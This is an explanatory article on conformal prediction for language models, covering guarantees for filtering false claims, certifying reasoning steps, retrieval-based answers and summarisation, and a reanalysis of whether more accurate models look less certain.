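| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | 0.88 | Yes |
| Marie Curie helped discover polonium | 0.80 | Yes |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1889 | 0.62 | No, in 1891 |
| Marie Curie's daughter Irène was born in 1897 | 0.41 | Yes |

What remains depends on the error rate:

| Error rate $\alpha$ | $k$ | Cut-off | Claims kept |
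|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.60 | Four, including the false one |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.75 | Three, all true |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | One, true |
| 0.05 | 10 | Infinite | None |

At $\alpha=0.2$ the method removes the wrong date, but also the true claim about Irène, which scored lower. At $\alpha=0.05$ there are too few calibration answers, so the method removes every claim.

The guarantee follows from the same rank argument as for prediction sets. The filtered answer is free of false claims exactly when the highest score among the original answer's false claims, here 0.62, is no higher than the cut-off. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, this happens with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

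Mohri and Hashimoto also draw a closer connection to prediction sets by treating an answer as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes every more specific birthplace in Kentucky, and the answer is true if the real birthplace is in that set. Deleting details makes the answer vaguer and the set larger, so the share of claims deleted from a long answer is roughly equivalent to set size in multiple choice.

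### How much text is lost

One false claim makes the whole answer count as an error. If an answer had ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 60% of the time. High targets therefore require deleting many claims unless the scores separate true claims from false ones very well.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (search queries) and MATH (competition problems). Before filtering, fewer than a third of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering increased the share of responses free of false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it produced a similar improvement while removing only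 about a tenth of the claims.

Most of the biographies became shorter but kept some of their claims. One, of a Colombian high jumper, lost every claim, leaving only an expression of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. Such an answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

Because so few answers were labelled, the result also depended on which ones were in the calibration half. Over 1,000 random splits, factuality averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between splits.

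Tolerating some errors can preserve more of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto tried requiring only 70% to 90% of the remaining claims to be true, depending on the dataset, but the gains were small. For models that describe images, *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) bounds the average share of false claims among those kept.

### Adapting the guarantee to the prompt

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found even greater losses on medical questions. They filtered answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, using the repetition score and a 90% target. On average, only 24% of claims remained.

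Their first remedy was to score each claim with a weighted combination of four existing scores, including repetition and the model's own assessment of the claim. They learned the weights that would keep as many claims as possible after calibration. At the same 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

The second remedy changes the target itself. The user asks to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the method estimates for each prompt how strong a guarantee is compatible with that. It does this in two stages:

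1. On one part of the data, it finds the error rate at which enough claims survive for each prompt, and trains a model to predict this rate from features of the prompt and answer.
2. On another part, it fits a cut-off that varies with those features, so that the stated probabilities match how often the filtered answers are free of false claims.

Write $p$ for the probability stated to the user, $I$ for a range such as 70% to 80%, and $G$ for a group of prompts, such as questions about medication. For ranges and groups chosen in advance, the method ensures

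$$P(\text{all kept claims are true}\mid p\in I,\ \text{prompt}\in G)=E[\,p\mid p\in I,\ \text{prompt}\in G\,].$$

This is a form of calibrated confidence. Among answers given a 70% to 80% probability of having no false claims, 70% to 80% have none.

For one question, about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering to meet a fixed 90% guarantee removed nearly the entire answer. The adaptive method kept nearly all of it but with a guarantee of only 63%, which still allows more than one answer in three to contain an unsupported claim. Across the medical questions, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The user gets a readable answer and a fair warning, but the warning doesn't make the answer more reliable.

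Another weakness of a fixed cut-off is that its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average but not necessarily for every group. Cherian and colleagues generated biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Their scores were worse at detecting false claims in this dataset, so they allowed up to three false claims per biography. With a single cut-off, biographies of obscure people exceeded this limit more often than those of famous people. A cut-off that depended on page views evened out the rates by deleting more claims from biographies of obscure people and fewer from those of famous people.

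*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result without defining groups in advance. A small neural network predicts a suitable cut-off for each prompt from a numerical representation of it. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and then calibrates one cut-off for the rescaled scores. The same raw score can therefore be acceptable for one prompt and too high for another. For example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.5 if the predicted cut-off is 0.6, but 1.5 if it is 0.2.

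They tested this on eight categories of prompts, such as inventions, landmarks and films, with a target of 80%. In the table, coverage means the share of filtered answers without a false claim:

| Model | Cut-off | Coverage, lowest to highest category | Average deviation from 80% | True claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Single | 73.3% to 85.6% | 3.60 points | 82.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Adaptive | 79.0% to 81.5% | 0.87 points | 82.0% |
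| Gemma 3 12B | Single | 65.1% to 87.7% | 6.45 points | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Adaptive | 77.7% to 81.4% | 0.85 points | 80.7% |

The adaptive method made coverage much more even across categories, although its results varied more between random splits of the data. But it hardly changed how much was deleted. Both methods removed about four out of five *true* claims, and the average Mistral answer kept fewer than four claims.

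The likely reason is that the scores identify false claims poorly. The best score that Rubashevskii and colleagues tried had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.36 for Mistral, where 1 is perfect and random scores reached 0.19. Adapting the cut-off can distribute the deletions more fairly, but deleting fewer claims at the same target requires better scores.

### Why steps of reasoning need each other

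Filtering claims one by one makes sense for a biography, because the claim about Curie's birthplace can be true even if the date given for her move to Paris is wrong. It makes less sense for a mathematical solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. The model calculated the slope from one pair of points, then from another pair, and set the two expressions equal. Ordinary filtering deleted the second slope but kept the step that set "these" equal. Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

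They therefore require *coherent factuality*, meaning that each step must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the earlier steps that were kept. They ask GPT-4o to draw a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that build on it. At every possible cut-off, the method removes the risky steps, then any step that depends on a removed one.

Suppose step C relies on A and B, and step D relies on C. The risk scores are 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. With a cut-off of 0.3, ordinary filtering would keep A, C and D. The graph method also removes C, because B is missing, and then D, because C is missing, leaving only A. The calibration uses these reduced solutions, so the cut-off accounts for the extra deletions. Applying the graph only after ordinary calibration also gives coherent solutions, but it tends to exceed the target and delete more than necessary.

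On GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, the graph method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps. At 85% coherent factuality, it kept nearly 90% of them. This is a much better tradeoff between factuality and the amount of text kept than on biographies, though GPT-4 also made fewer errors on the MATH problems before filtering.

The filtered solutions also helped as starting points for a second attempt. GPT's error rate on the problems was 28% when it started from scratch. With $\alpha=0.05$, it fell to 10% when the model completed a coherently filtered solution, but only to 26% when it completed one filtered claim by claim.

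The method depends on a usable graph. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and for biographies it produced meaningless graphs, some of them circular.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROP, a method that doesn't use graphs. CROP keeps the steps before the first one whose risk score exceeds a cut-off, and removes the rest. In calibration, a solution counts as a failure if the part kept contains a step that the annotators marked as wrong. CROP picks the highest cut-off at which the failures, plus one for the new solution, make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ solutions. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to misses. Under exchangeability, the part kept from a new solution contains a marked error with probability at most $\alpha$.

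One example shows why the order of the steps matters. James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The task is to find the percentage of his cards that are now water cards. The model correctly calculates that 32 water cards are left, but gives the new total as 104 instead of 96 because it does not subtract the lost cards. This step had a risk score of 0.473, well above the cut-off of 0.156. The final answer, 31%, had a risk score of 0.000 because it follows correctly from the wrong total, so filtering by score alone would have kept it. CROP kept only the steps before the mistake, and a second model continued from there to the correct answer, 33%.

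With $\alpha=0.05$, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on a set of arithmetic problems and 81.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accepting or rejecting whole solutions at the same error rate kept 95.8% and 77.9%. CROP returned nothing for 6.4% of the GSM8K solutions.

Cheung and colleagues then gave the retained steps to four models and asked them to finish the problems. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this gave higher accuracy than the question alone, the full solution or whole-solution filtering. The largest gain over the best alternative was 5.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on both datasets, perhaps because a model from the same family had written the original solutions and it tended to repeat their mistakes.

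A score with a higher AUROC did not always let CROP keep more steps, because a single early false alarm cuts off the rest of a correct solution. CROP also removes correct later steps that do not depend on the mistake, which a good dependency graph could preserve.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested conformal filtering in this setting in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They gave the models reference texts that should contain everything needed to answer, so bad retrieval could not explain the errors.

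Their starting point was that the usual measure, the share of answers without false claims, rewards empty answers. They added four measures of usefulness:

- The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- *Non-vacuous factuality* is the share without false claims among the non-empty answers only.
- *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
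- *Conditional sufficient correctness* is the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering, which separates damage done by the filter from gaps in the original answer.

Suppose filtering removes every claim from 40 of 100 answers, and 48 of the other 60 contain only true claims. Ordinary factuality is 88%, because the empty answers count as correct. The non-empty rate is 60%, and non-vacuous factuality, which counts only the non-empty answers, is 80%. A user who receives a non-empty answer therefore faces a 20% risk of at least one false claim, although someone who saw only the 88% figure would expect 12%.

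At high targets, every score that Chen and colleagues tried kept only a limited share of the true claims. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Bigger Llama models kept more, but Qwen3 models performed worse with size, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion. On biographies, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the general language models, and used less than a hundredth of the computation that one of those models required.

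They also tested calibration claims from a different model. Smaller open models wrote the test answers, and the cut-off was set using either 50 of their own answers or the GPT-4 data that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With the GPT-4 data, factuality often fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some scoring methods still kept factuality at the target with one model, but they removed many more true claims and missed the target with other models.

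This is expected when exchangeability fails, because a cut-off that removes GPT-4's mistakes may not remove another model's. Part of the drop could also come from different standards for judging whether a claim is true, since people labelled the GPT-4 claims, while GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the claims in the new experiments.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Factuality dropped sharply. It returned to the target when they put the same proportion of falsehoods into the calibration data, but many more answers ended up empty. The scores did not separate the planted claims from true ones, so only a very high cut-off was safe.

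### What counts as true

The guarantee concerns claims labeled "true", so its meaning depends on how a study divides answers into claims and who labels them.

Rubashevskii and colleagues illustrate splitting with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the 3rd century BC". If the sentence is split into two claims, the first can be kept even if the date is wrong; otherwise both parts are kept or removed together. Finer splitting also changes the percentage of claims kept, so retention figures from studies with different splitters are not strictly comparable. The guarantee applies to the merged text only if the merging model neither adds nor drops anything.

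The papers also differ in how they judge claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims themselves using Google and treated unverifiable claims as false. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare medical claims with a reference answer, often written by another language model. A true claim can count as unsupported if the reference answer doesn't mention it. For reasoning, Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that whether a step "follows" depends on the reader, since a mathematician needs fewer intermediate steps than a schoolchild.

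As in question answering, labels that are too strict only cause more text to be removed, while labels that are too lenient weaken the guarantee. If the labeller accepts a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a nominal 90% guarantee is only an 85% guarantee.

It is hard to know how large this effect is in practice. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 biographical claims. The model's labels matched the students' 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the two students' labels matched each other 73.0% of the time. The model may label as well as either student, but with this much disagreement, a 95% target has a precise meaning only relative to one labeller.

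## How is conformal prediction used in summarisation?

A filter that deletes doubtful claims can make a text more accurate and still remove something the reader needed. In a summary, such an omission may do as much harm as an error. Researchers have applied conformal prediction to summarisation in three ways, and the resulting guarantees have little in common:

| Use | What the model does | What 90% coverage means | What grows with uncertainty |
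|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a summary | Picks from a fixed list | The right option is in the set for 90% of articles | Number of options |
| Sampling summaries | Writes several | At least one is acceptable for 90% of articles | Number of summaries |
| Selecting sentences | Scores the sentences of the source | The summary keeps enough of the important ones for 90% of documents | Length of the summary |

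### Choosing among given summaries

In their 2024 benchmark, Ye and colleagues tested summarisation as a multiple-choice task, in which models picked summaries instead of writing them. They did this because generated text varies from one sample to the next and they saw no reproducible way to measure its uncertainty.

The 10,000 items came from HaluEval, a benchmark about invented content, which gives two candidate summaries for each news article. Ye and colleagues added two summaries drawn at random from other articles, plus the options "I don't know" and "None of the above". They then applied the usual conformal steps to the probabilities of the six option letters, with $\alpha=0.1$.

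These additions hardly make the task harder. A summary of a different article is easy to rule out because it is about other people and events, and the last two options are never correct. Suppose a model could eliminate all four but only guess between the two original candidates. It could reach 90% coverage by returning both candidates on four questions out of five and one of them on the fifth. Its average set size would be 1.8 out of 6, so it would look fairly certain even though it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

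The task measures recognition, so a model that could tell the summaries apart might still write poor ones. It also assumes one right answer, but an article has many good summaries.

### Sampling until one summary is acceptable

Quach and colleagues tested their sampling method, which has a calibrated stopping rule, on summarising news articles and on writing radiology reports from chest X-rays. The models could generate up to 20 texts per case.

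For the news articles, they used T5-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on news summaries. A summary was acceptable if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was at least 0.35. For the X-rays, they combined an image model with GPT-2 small. Another model, CheXbert, labelled each of 14 conditions in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. A report was acceptable only if all 14 labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

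The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the allowed rate in either task. The sets were not clearly smaller than those from keeping the first $k$ samples, although that method was much weaker on trivia questions. For long texts, the best scoring rule helped mainly by reducing the number of samples drawn after an acceptable text had appeared.

One of the published examples shows how much the result depends on the acceptability check. The article to be summarised is about part of a boat, probably from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, found off the coast of Oregon. According to the human summary, the debris contained fish from Japanese waters and would end up in a landfill. The first sampled summary to pass was the 19th, which mentions neither the fish nor the landfill. The 13th mentions both but failed, as did the 16th, which says almost the same as the 19th.

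Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee stays valid if the check is too strict, but this one seems to be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The X-ray check has a different weakness because CheXbert's labels don't record which side a finding is on. One accepted report placed scarring only at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist had described it at the top of both lungs and at the base of the left.

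The target in these examples also seems easy to meet. Quach and colleagues list an error rate of 0.7, which would allow 70% of sets to contain no acceptable text, although one caption gives the risk as 0.3.

A reader given eight summaries of the boat story still has to choose one. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second threshold for selecting which sentences to highlight. They set it so that, with a chosen probability, all the highlighted sentences are acceptable. In the boat example, the highlighted sentences give the likely origin of the debris and leave out minor details.

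Quach and colleagues consider real users the most reliable judges of acceptability, but also costly. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal guarantees to generated outputs more generally and lets people judge the calibration outputs even when no reference text exists.

### Keeping the important sentences

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, addressed omissions directly. Their method produces an *extractive* summary, one made of sentences copied from the document. The user chooses two numbers: $\beta$, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and $\alpha$, the share of summaries that may fall short of this. The method then works as follows:

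1. A language model gives every sentence an importance score between 0 and 1.
2. In each of $n$ calibration documents, labels show which sentences are important. The method finds the highest cut-off that would keep at least a share $\beta$ of them.
3. It sorts these $n$ cut-offs and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with $k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, rounded down.
4. From a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above the threshold.

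The threshold comes from the low end of the list because a lower threshold is safer here. When filtering out false claims, a higher one is safer. Otherwise the rank argument is the same, and if the documents are exchangeable and no two cut-offs are equal, it gives

$$1-\alpha\le P(\text{share of important sentences kept}\ge\beta)<1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Take an invented hospital note with ten sentences:

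| Sentence | Score | Important? |
|---|---|---|
| A 67-year-old man came in with chest pain | 0.90 | Yes |
| He drove himself to the hospital | 0.15 | No |
| The pain had started two hours earlier | 0.70 | Yes |
| He takes a blood thinner | 0.55 | Yes |
| He is allergic to penicillin | 0.35 | Yes |
| The waiting room was busy | 0.05 | No |
| His heart tracing was normal | 0.80 | Yes |
| His daughter is a teacher | 0.12 | No |
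| He last ate at noon | 0.45 | No |
| He would like his letter by post | 0.22 | No |

If this were a calibration document, its cut-off for $\beta=0.8$ would be 0.55, which keeps four of the five important sentences. For $\beta=1$ it would be 0.35. But suppose it is a new document, and that nine others serve as calibration data. Their two lowest cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.40 for $\beta=0.8$, and 0.10 and 0.20 for $\beta=1$. With nine documents, $k$ is 2 for $\alpha=0.2$ and 1 for $\alpha=0.1$:

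| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Threshold | Sentences kept | Important sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 7 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 | 5 of 5 |

The shortest summary leaves out the penicillin allergy but still counts as a success, because the guarantee gives all important sentences equal weight. With the strictest settings, the summary leaves out only the sentence about the busy waiting room.

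### How much text the method removes

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on five collections of documents, one of them in two versions, with 100 calibration documents each. The last column gives the average share of sentences removed at $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.8$, with importance scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Documents | Average sentences | Important | Source of labels | Removed |
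|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 46 | 10% | Experts | 37% |
| Chinese customer service chats | 26 | 27% | Supplied with the data | 49% |
| News articles | 31 | 10% | Matching to human summaries | 26% |
| Scientific papers, main parts | 41 | 6% | Matching to human summaries | 41% |
| Scientific papers, full text | 216 | 1.4% | Matching to human summaries | 47% |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 6 | 81% | GPT-4o mini | 14% |

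Coverage, here the share of summaries that keep enough important sentences, averaged close to the target across random splits of the data. With a target of 80%, coverage on the earnings calls averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between splits. With only 25 calibration documents, the standard deviation was 8 points.

The summaries are long, however. Only a tenth of the sentences in the earnings calls are important, but the method keeps almost two thirds of all sentences. The threshold has to be low enough to keep important sentences that scored poorly in some documents, so it also keeps many unimportant sentences in the others. When GPT-4o mini picked the important sentences without conformal prediction, its summaries were shorter for the same share of important content, but the user couldn't choose that share.

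Better importance scores make the summaries shorter. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written description of importance with labelled examples. It scores each sentence in four rounds, choosing the examples in a different way each time, and averages the results. Averaging helps when the errors differ between rounds. If one round gives two important sentences 0.2 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, each sentence averages 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps both. Averaging doesn't help if both rounds give the same important sentence 0.2, because its average is still 0.2.

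Coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on seven datasets, which also included legal contracts and question answering. At the same coverage, the method retained up to about 50% less text than a hand-written prompt with the same model. The method needs four model calls per document instead of one, and 150 to 440 labelled examples per task.

### When a model rewrites the summary

Sentences copied from different parts of a document may not read well together. Kuwahara and colleagues therefore tried asking GPT-4o mini to improve the flow while retaining all the information. The guarantee doesn't extend to the rewritten text, because the calibration covers only the selection of sentences and the model may drop information when rewriting them.

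On the earnings calls, with a target of 80%, rewriting lowered coverage. Coverage was still much higher than when the model was asked to summarise the whole call and keep a stated share of the important content, which it did in only 55% to 70% of summaries, at about the same length. GPT-4o mini also judged which content had survived, so it was partly evaluating its own output. Guaranteeing the final text would require including the rewriting in the calibration and checking which content remains after rewriting at each threshold.

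Another option is to leave the model's summary as it is and warn the reader about likely omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical summaries by listing source sentences that seem important but absent from the summary. Two thresholds decide which sentences are listed. Bedi and colleagues calibrate them jointly, using Learn Then Test, so that with 95% confidence the expected share of omissions left off the list is at most $\alpha$. Their system also flags unsupported sentences.

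With $\alpha=0.15$, the lists missed an average of 2.0% to 10.4% of omissions across five datasets. Bedi and colleagues also tried calibrating only the importance threshold, then using an uncalibrated cut-off to remove sentences that the summary seemed to cover. Those lists missed 18.8% to 49.8% of omissions. As with rewriting, a step added after calibration can remove content that the guarantee was meant to cover.

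The lists can be long. They contained 26% of source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 29% for doctor-patient conversations, but 62% to 72% for the three datasets with longer documents. A reader would have to check about 236 sentences per patient document in one hospital's discharge records. Because the guarantee applies to an average share, 56% to 94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that was not on the list.

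In a small study, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. With the flags, the clinician or the system caught 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone, and the reviews took no longer. Clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3% of omissions when they had the flags, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Who decides what is important

All these figures depend on someone's judgement of which sentences are important. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may need different things from the same hospital notes. Using a language model to label the sentences adds another problem. If the same model also scores them, the scores and labels may agree only because they come from the same model.

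Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 for the labels and the related GPT-5-mini for the scores, then compared the results with two clinicians' judgements. On 15 doctor-patient conversations, the lists missed 3.3% of omissions according to GPT-5's labels, 6.7% according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, against a target of 15%. A summary can evidently meet the target for one reader and miss it for another, although the sample is tiny and the two clinicians' figures were almost the same on hospital records, at 9.9% and 9.7%. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest letting each user label the calibration documents, so that each has a separate threshold. In their tests on earnings calls, 50 labelled documents worked nearly as well as 100.

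## Which models looked less certain despite higher accuracy?

Ye and colleagues had models pick a summary from a list, which avoided the question of what belongs in one. They also turned four other tasks into multiple choice so they could compare the set sizes of many models under the same rules. The claim that more accurate models may be less certain comes from this comparison. It covers openly available models from 2023 and early 2024, which are weak by today's standards.

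### One format for five tasks

Ye and colleagues prepared 10,000 questions for each task:

| Task | Source | What the model has to pick | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU | The answer to an exam-style question | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | The answer to a question that requires reading between the lines of an everyday story | 5 |
| Commonsense inference | HellaSwag | The most likely continuation of an event | 5 |
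| Dialogue | HaluEval | The best reply in a conversation | 3 |
| Summarisation | HaluEval | The best summary of a news article | 1 |

As in the summarisation task, every question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct.

The study set $\alpha=0.1$, calibrated on half of each task's questions and tested on the other half. Each model was tested with three prompts: the question alone, the question with a general instruction, and the question with an instruction written for the task. Each published set size is the average of six results, one for each combination of prompt and nonconformity score (LAC or APS). If a set was empty, the study added the model's top answer, so every set contains at least one answer.

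### Accuracy and certainty mostly rise together

The main comparison has ten models of 6 to 14 billion parameters. (The number in a model's name gives its size, so Yi-6B has about 6 billion.) These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 | 92.9% |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 | 91.8% |
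| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | 91.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 | 92.1% |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 | 91.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | 90.5% |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 90.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 90.2% |

Less accurate models have larger prediction sets, with the sole exception of InternLM-7B. Falcon-7B, the least accurate model, does about as well as random guessing among the four real options, and its sets are correspondingly large.

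Ye and colleagues also give averages for seven more models, most of them larger. The 17 models form 136 pairs, and the more accurate model has the larger average set size in only six. In three of those six, the set sizes differ by 0.02 or less. The other three involve InternLM-7B. The correlation between accuracy and set size across the 17 models is −0.98.

Exceptions are more common within single tasks. The ten models in the table form 45 pairs, which gives 225 comparisons over five tasks. In 29 of these, the more accurate model had the larger sets. The accuracy gap was below five percentage points in 16 of the 29, and InternLM-7B was the more accurate model in ten.

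The paper's wording fits these numbers. Ye and colleagues write in the abstract that models with higher accuracy "may exhibit lower certainty", and in their conference slides that higher accuracy "does not necessarily indicate lower uncertainty". A survey, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), summarises the result as an inverse correlation between accuracy and certainty "in some cases". That is misleading, because accuracy and certainty are strongly positively correlated across models, and a few pairs in which the more accurate model is less certain don't amount to an inverse correlation.

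### The four pairs behind the claim

Ye and colleagues highlight four pairs in which the model with much higher accuracy also had larger sets. In a separate check, they removed the two options that are never right. The last column shows what happened to the same pairs:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Set size, six options | Set size, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 2.02 | 1.54 |
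| | Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Question answering | Qwen-7B | 55.2% | 3.26 | 2.78 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 45.6% | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B | 43.7% | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| | MPT-7B | 24.4% | 3.59 | 3.75 |
| Summarisation | InternLM-7B | 34.4% | 4.47 | 3.69 |
| | Falcon-7B | 24.7% | 3.92 | 3.77 |

With four options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in all four pairs. Averaged over the tasks, only one of the 136 pairs of models is still in the wrong order: Llama-2-13B has larger sets than Qwen-7B, and their accuracies differ by about half a point. (These accuracies come from the six-option test. Removing the extra options should hardly change them, because every model chose one of the two as its top answer on fewer than 6% of the questions in any task.)

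The extra options can matter even when they are rarely the top answer, because a prediction set also includes lower-ranked options. This is clearest in InternLM-7B's summarisation sets, which averaged 4.47 options. Only four options can ever be right, so many of these sets contained "I don't know" or "None of the above". Sets drawn from the four real options without a model would have averaged 3.6. InternLM-7B looked very uncertain on this task largely because its sets included options that a user could have ruled out in advance.

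A model that gives some probability to "I don't know" may be less certain, but the calibration treats that option as wrong, so including it enlarges the prediction set without improving coverage. Ye and colleagues nevertheless consider the set sizes with and without the extra options broadly consistent. They keep the options because these make the tasks harder and separate the models better. Without them, Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B all have an average set size of 1.89.

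Unequal coverage also affects two of the pairs. In commonsense inference, Qwen-14B's sets contained the right answer 95.3% of the time, against 92.4% for Yi-6B. In question answering, Qwen-7B's coverage was 92.8% and Llama-2-7B's was 91.4%. Higher coverage therefore accounts for some of the two Qwen models' apparent uncertainty. The coverage above the target comes mainly from APS, and under LAC alone Qwen-14B had smaller sets than Yi-6B.

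Ye and colleagues report no error bars, so it is also hard to tell which differences are larger than chance. With 5,000 calibration questions, coverage typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points from one random split to another. In the MMLU subjects that Kumar and colleagues tested, raising coverage by one percentage point added roughly 0.04 to 0.08 options to the average set. By this rough estimate, the choice of split alone could change a model's average set size by 0.02 or 0.03. The gaps of 0.04 in dialogue and 0.06 in question answering could therefore be noise, but the gaps of 0.14 and 0.55 in the other two tasks probably are not.

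On summarisation, the LAC set sizes of four large models also varied by 0.06 to 0.15 when only the prompt changed. Averaging over three prompts reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

The calibration method also affects which models look less certain. Ye and colleagues normally set a separate threshold for each task. When they pooled the tasks and used a single threshold, every model's average set grew, and the number of pairs in which the more accurate model had larger sets rose from six to eight out of 136. Yi-34B, the most accurate model at 81.5%, had larger sets than Qwen-72B with the single threshold (2.18 against 2.10) but smaller sets with separate thresholds (1.93 against 2.06).

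All of this carries over to any ranking built on set size. In an earlier version of the paper, Ye and colleagues proposed one, called uncertainty-aware accuracy:

$$\mathrm{UAcc}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{average set size}}\times\sqrt{\text{number of options}}$$

The square root in UAcc only changes the scale, as long as all models are given the same number of options. On summarisation, Mistral-7B was more accurate than Llama-2-13B (62.2% against 60.1%), but Llama-2-13B had smaller prediction sets and a higher UAcc (66.0 against 64.3). A model that often includes "I don't know" in its sets gets a lower UAcc even if its top answers are right.

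### Larger models of the same family

Comparing models from different companies mixes the effect of size with differences in training. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within the same family. They had the most sizes for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each cell below gives accuracy, partly from Ye and colleagues' code repository, followed by average set size:

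| Task | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 44.8%, 3.20 | 55.2%, 3.26 | 64.3%, 2.80 | 72.5%, 2.45 |
| Reading comprehension | 64.1%, 2.58 | 83.9%, 2.15 | 91.5%, 1.74 | 91.9%, 1.90 |
| Commonsense inference | 36.5%, 3.49 | 63.7%, 2.28 | 91.0%, 2.02 | 88.1%, 1.80 |
| Dialogue | 35.5%, 3.45 | 64.0%, 2.51 | 73.9%, 1.94 | 77.1%, 2.09 |
| Summarisation | 30.8%, 4.18 | 32.5%, 2.92 | 49.3%, 2.37 | 60.6%, 2.06 |
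| Average | 42.3%, 3.38 | 59.9%, 2.63 | 74.0%, 2.17 | 78.1%, 2.06 |

As the Qwen models grow from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, their prediction sets shrink at every step except for a small increase in question answering between the two smallest models. From 14 to 72 billion, the sets shrink on three tasks but grow on reading comprehension and dialogue, even though the larger model is more accurate on both. On commonsense inference, Qwen-72B is less accurate than Qwen-14B but has smaller sets.

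With four options, the dialogue exception disappears because Qwen-72B's sets average 1.59 and Qwen-14B's 1.67. The reading comprehension exception remains, with averages of 1.52 for Qwen-72B and 1.41 for Qwen-14B, but the two models are almost equally accurate there. Their accuracies differ by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test questions.

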